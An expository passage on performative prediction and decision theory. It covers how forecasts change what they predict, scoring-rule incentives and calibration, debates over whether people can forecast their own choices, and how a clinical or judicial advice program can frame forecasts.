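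Even when an accurate announcement exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model this requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people will believe him. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

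### When a forecaster can choose what comes true

Researchers in machine learning now study such reactions under the name *performative prediction*, which covers any prediction that influences what it predicts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple models. In the first, the true probability drifts towards the forecast:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × old probability,

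where α (alpha) is the strength of the influence. In the second, a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, announcing 90% reduces it to about 64%. By the model's formula, the accurate announcement is about 78%.

In the drift model, if α is below 1, the only accurate forecast is the person's original probability of acting. If α is 1, the person acts with whatever probability the forecaster announces, so every forecast is accurate and the forecaster controls how likely the action is. If he is paid more for a smaller squared error, he has a reason to announce 0% or 100%, because an accurate forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and 0.25 when p is 0.5.

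This also shows how little calibration guarantees when forecasts affect outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), which does not assume smooth responses, notes that a predictor can satisfy a demanding form of calibration and still have the largest possible expected loss. For example, a forecaster who always announces 50% to these suggestible people is perfectly calibrated, but no other announcement would have a larger expected error.

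*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) looks for training methods that give a forecaster no reason to prefer one accurate forecast to another. One method treats the current outcome probability as given, fits the forecast to it, lets people react and then repeats the process. If the process converges, it reaches a fixed point, a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. The starting point determines which fixed point it reaches, even if another would earn a better score. This removes one motive for a forecaster to steer a doctor it advises, but her decision may still depend on which forecast the process reached.

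### Can she forecast her own decision?

The one forecast a person can't avoid hearing is her own. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that while she is deliberating, her model of the decision should contain no probabilities for the options she is choosing between, a view Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

One argument for this uses bets. Economists often measure how likely someone thinks an event is by the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose a doctor thinks ordering a test and waiting are about equally good, and somebody offers her a bet that costs £90 and pays £100 if she orders the test. She can accept, order the test and be sure of a £10 profit. Her willingness to bet therefore shows that she can control the outcome, not how likely she thought it was before the offer.

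Another argument is that such probabilities would be useless. A judge deciding whether to release or detain a defendant needs to compare what would follow from each choice, and that comparison is the same whether she is 30% or 70% likely to release him.

Critics such as Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek reply that a person can have expectations about her own choices even if bets are a bad way of measuring them. Such expectations can also be useful, since a doctor who knows that she nearly always orders a scan for a certain complaint can warn the radiology department, or ask herself whether it has become a habit. The argument that these expectations are useless is a convincing reason to leave them out of the comparison of options, but a much weaker reason to think that a deliberating person cannot have them. Neither this argument nor the one about bets applies to a designer, who is forecasting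 somebody else's decisions.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa, quoted in *Decision theory presupposes free will* (List, 2024), says that a rational person has to consider all her options but also has to notice regularities in her own behaviour. These requirements can conflict, because she may have to treat an act as possible even though she knows she won't perform it. Gilboa concludes that free will is an illusion, but one that rational choice requires.

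According to List, a predictable choice can still be free. He doesn't drink alcohol, so anyone who knows him can predict that he won't order a beer in a bar, but he could still order one. The prediction relies on his preferences, which make one choice sensible without making the others impossible. He contrasts this with an eclipse, which astronomers predict from laws that leave no alternative.

List mainly argues that decision theory makes little sense unless people have real alternatives. The theory starts with a menu of options and identifies the rational ones. If only one option were ever possible, advice would be either pointless, because it recommended that option, or impossible to follow. Economists' records of what people choose from each menu would also be odd, because the menus would include options that somebody wrongly believed the person had. List then argues that the best explanations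 of human behaviour depend on free will, so there is provisional reason to believe in it, just as physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain what they observe.

Whether this argument succeeds depends on what makes an option possible. List requires that events could really continue in more than one way. On the older view of Hobbes, Locke and Hume, it is enough that the decision maker would have acted differently if she had preferred to. This weaker condition also gives her a menu of options, makes advice useful and lets economists record her choices, and it is compatible with every decision having a cause. So decision theory presupposes that people have options, but it is less clear that it presupposes more than one way for events to continue.

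*Free will belief as a consequence of model-based reinforcement learning* (Rehn, 2021) proposes a measure of freedom that conflicts with List's example. It converts the values a person sees in her options into probabilities and takes their entropy, as Douer and Meyer do to measure responsibility. Two equally attractive options score 1, while a choice with one overwhelming favourite scores close to 0, so List at the bar would have almost no freedom. The measure describes how close a decision is, which is useful for estimating how easily advice could change it, but a person can be free to take an option she doesn't want.

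### What an adviser can safely forecast

An adviser can avoid the paradox by forecasting what would follow from each option. Suppose a judge sees a program's forecasts that a defendant has a 20% chance of offending if she releases him and no chance if she detains him. Her choice can't make either forecast wrong, even if she is determined to spite the program.

A forecast that doesn't specify the decision lacks this protection. If the program predicts only that a defendant will probably offend, and the judge detains him because she believes it, her decision makes the forecast wrong.

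Forecasts for each option can still be wrong, for example if the judge releases the defendant under stricter conditions than usual, or if the people she releases are safer than others with the same record. Neither problem is a paradox, and a designer can reduce both by collecting better data.

A doctor who refuses the recommendation "Order the test" doesn't prove it false, because it isn't a prediction. "You will probably order the test" is a prediction, so a program that shows her one needs it to still be accurate after she has read it. There may be no such prediction if her decision changes abruptly when the stated probability crosses a threshold.

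The designer can still forecast the doctor's decisions privately. McLaughlin and Spiess's potential decisions describe what she would do after each message she might receive. Suppose the designer estimates that she will order the test in 60% of cases if the program recommends it and in 30% if the program makes no recommendation. These figures already include her reaction to the message, so he can use them to choose a message without causing the regress. They may no longer be accurate if he shows them to her.

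It can be hard to keep a prediction private, however. Anyone who knows how TeamRules chooses when to advise can infer a prediction of acceptance from every recommendation. Someone who cared only about defying the program could then refuse every recommendation. This is Scriven's case of a secret prediction that the person works out for herself, and here she needs hardly any calculation to do so.

Few professionals are likely to meet Scriven's second condition, which requires them to care more about surprising the program than about making a good decision. Scriven accepts that his theorem doesn't apply to people without that motive, who may be predictable even when they know the forecast. A hospital could therefore explain how its program chooses when to advise, and most of the program's forecasts would probably still be correct. They would be most likely to fail when a decision is close, because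 a small wish to be contrary could then change it.

### Choices without probabilities

Private forecasts of this kind assume there is a reliable probability to estimate. Aaronson argues that some human choices may not have one. He compares two bugs in a computer program. One appears only when a random number generator produces 3456, so the programmer can calculate how rarely it will occur. The other appears only when a user types 3456, and the programmer can't say how likely that is, because the user may need that particular number. Economists call the second kind of doubt *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s.

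Aaronson suggests that human choices might be uncertain in this way at the level of physics. According to quantum mechanics, nobody can copy an unknown microscopic state exactly, so it may be impossible to learn enough about a brain to give accurate odds for what it will do next. He presents this as a hypothesis that science could refute by showing that outsiders can predict people as well as they can predict a computer that uses random numbers. He remains sceptical of the hypothesis himself.

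Predictions of simple choices have beaten chance, but current evidence is far from settling whether accurate probabilities exist for every choice. In one study Aaronson cites, researchers used brain scans to predict, four or more seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press, and were right about 60% of the time. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys people would press next from their earlier presses, and it was right about 70% of the time.

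Some statisticians reject the idea that uncertainty can exist without a probability. They argue that anyone who has to act under uncertainty can be made to reveal a probability through the bets she accepts. Aaronson replies that this assumes she would always take one side of a bet, when she might reasonably refuse both. He also points out that two rational people can start from different probabilities, so even if each has one, there may be no correct probability for them to agree on.

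List's point that a predictable choice can still be free also counts against Aaronson, who tends to think that a system could not have free will if its choices were completely predictable, even if only the odds of each choice were known. It is hard to see how the doctor who always orders a heart test for crushing chest pain would be freer if nobody could say how likely she was to order it.

A designer who accepts Aaronson's hypothesis can still build a model, but has to replace single probabilities with ranges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommendation gains 5 if a doctor follows it and loses 10 if she rejects it, compared with saying nothing. If she rejects it with probability q, it is worth 5 − 15q on average. If the designer can say only that q is between 10% and 30%, the recommendation is worth between 0.5 and 3.5, so he should make it. If q could be as high as 40%, the value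 could fall to −1, and he could no longer tell from the model whether advising her was better than saying nothing.

More data might narrow the range. But if her choices have no fixed probabilities, a narrow range from last year might not hold this year, no matter how many cases the designer had recorded.
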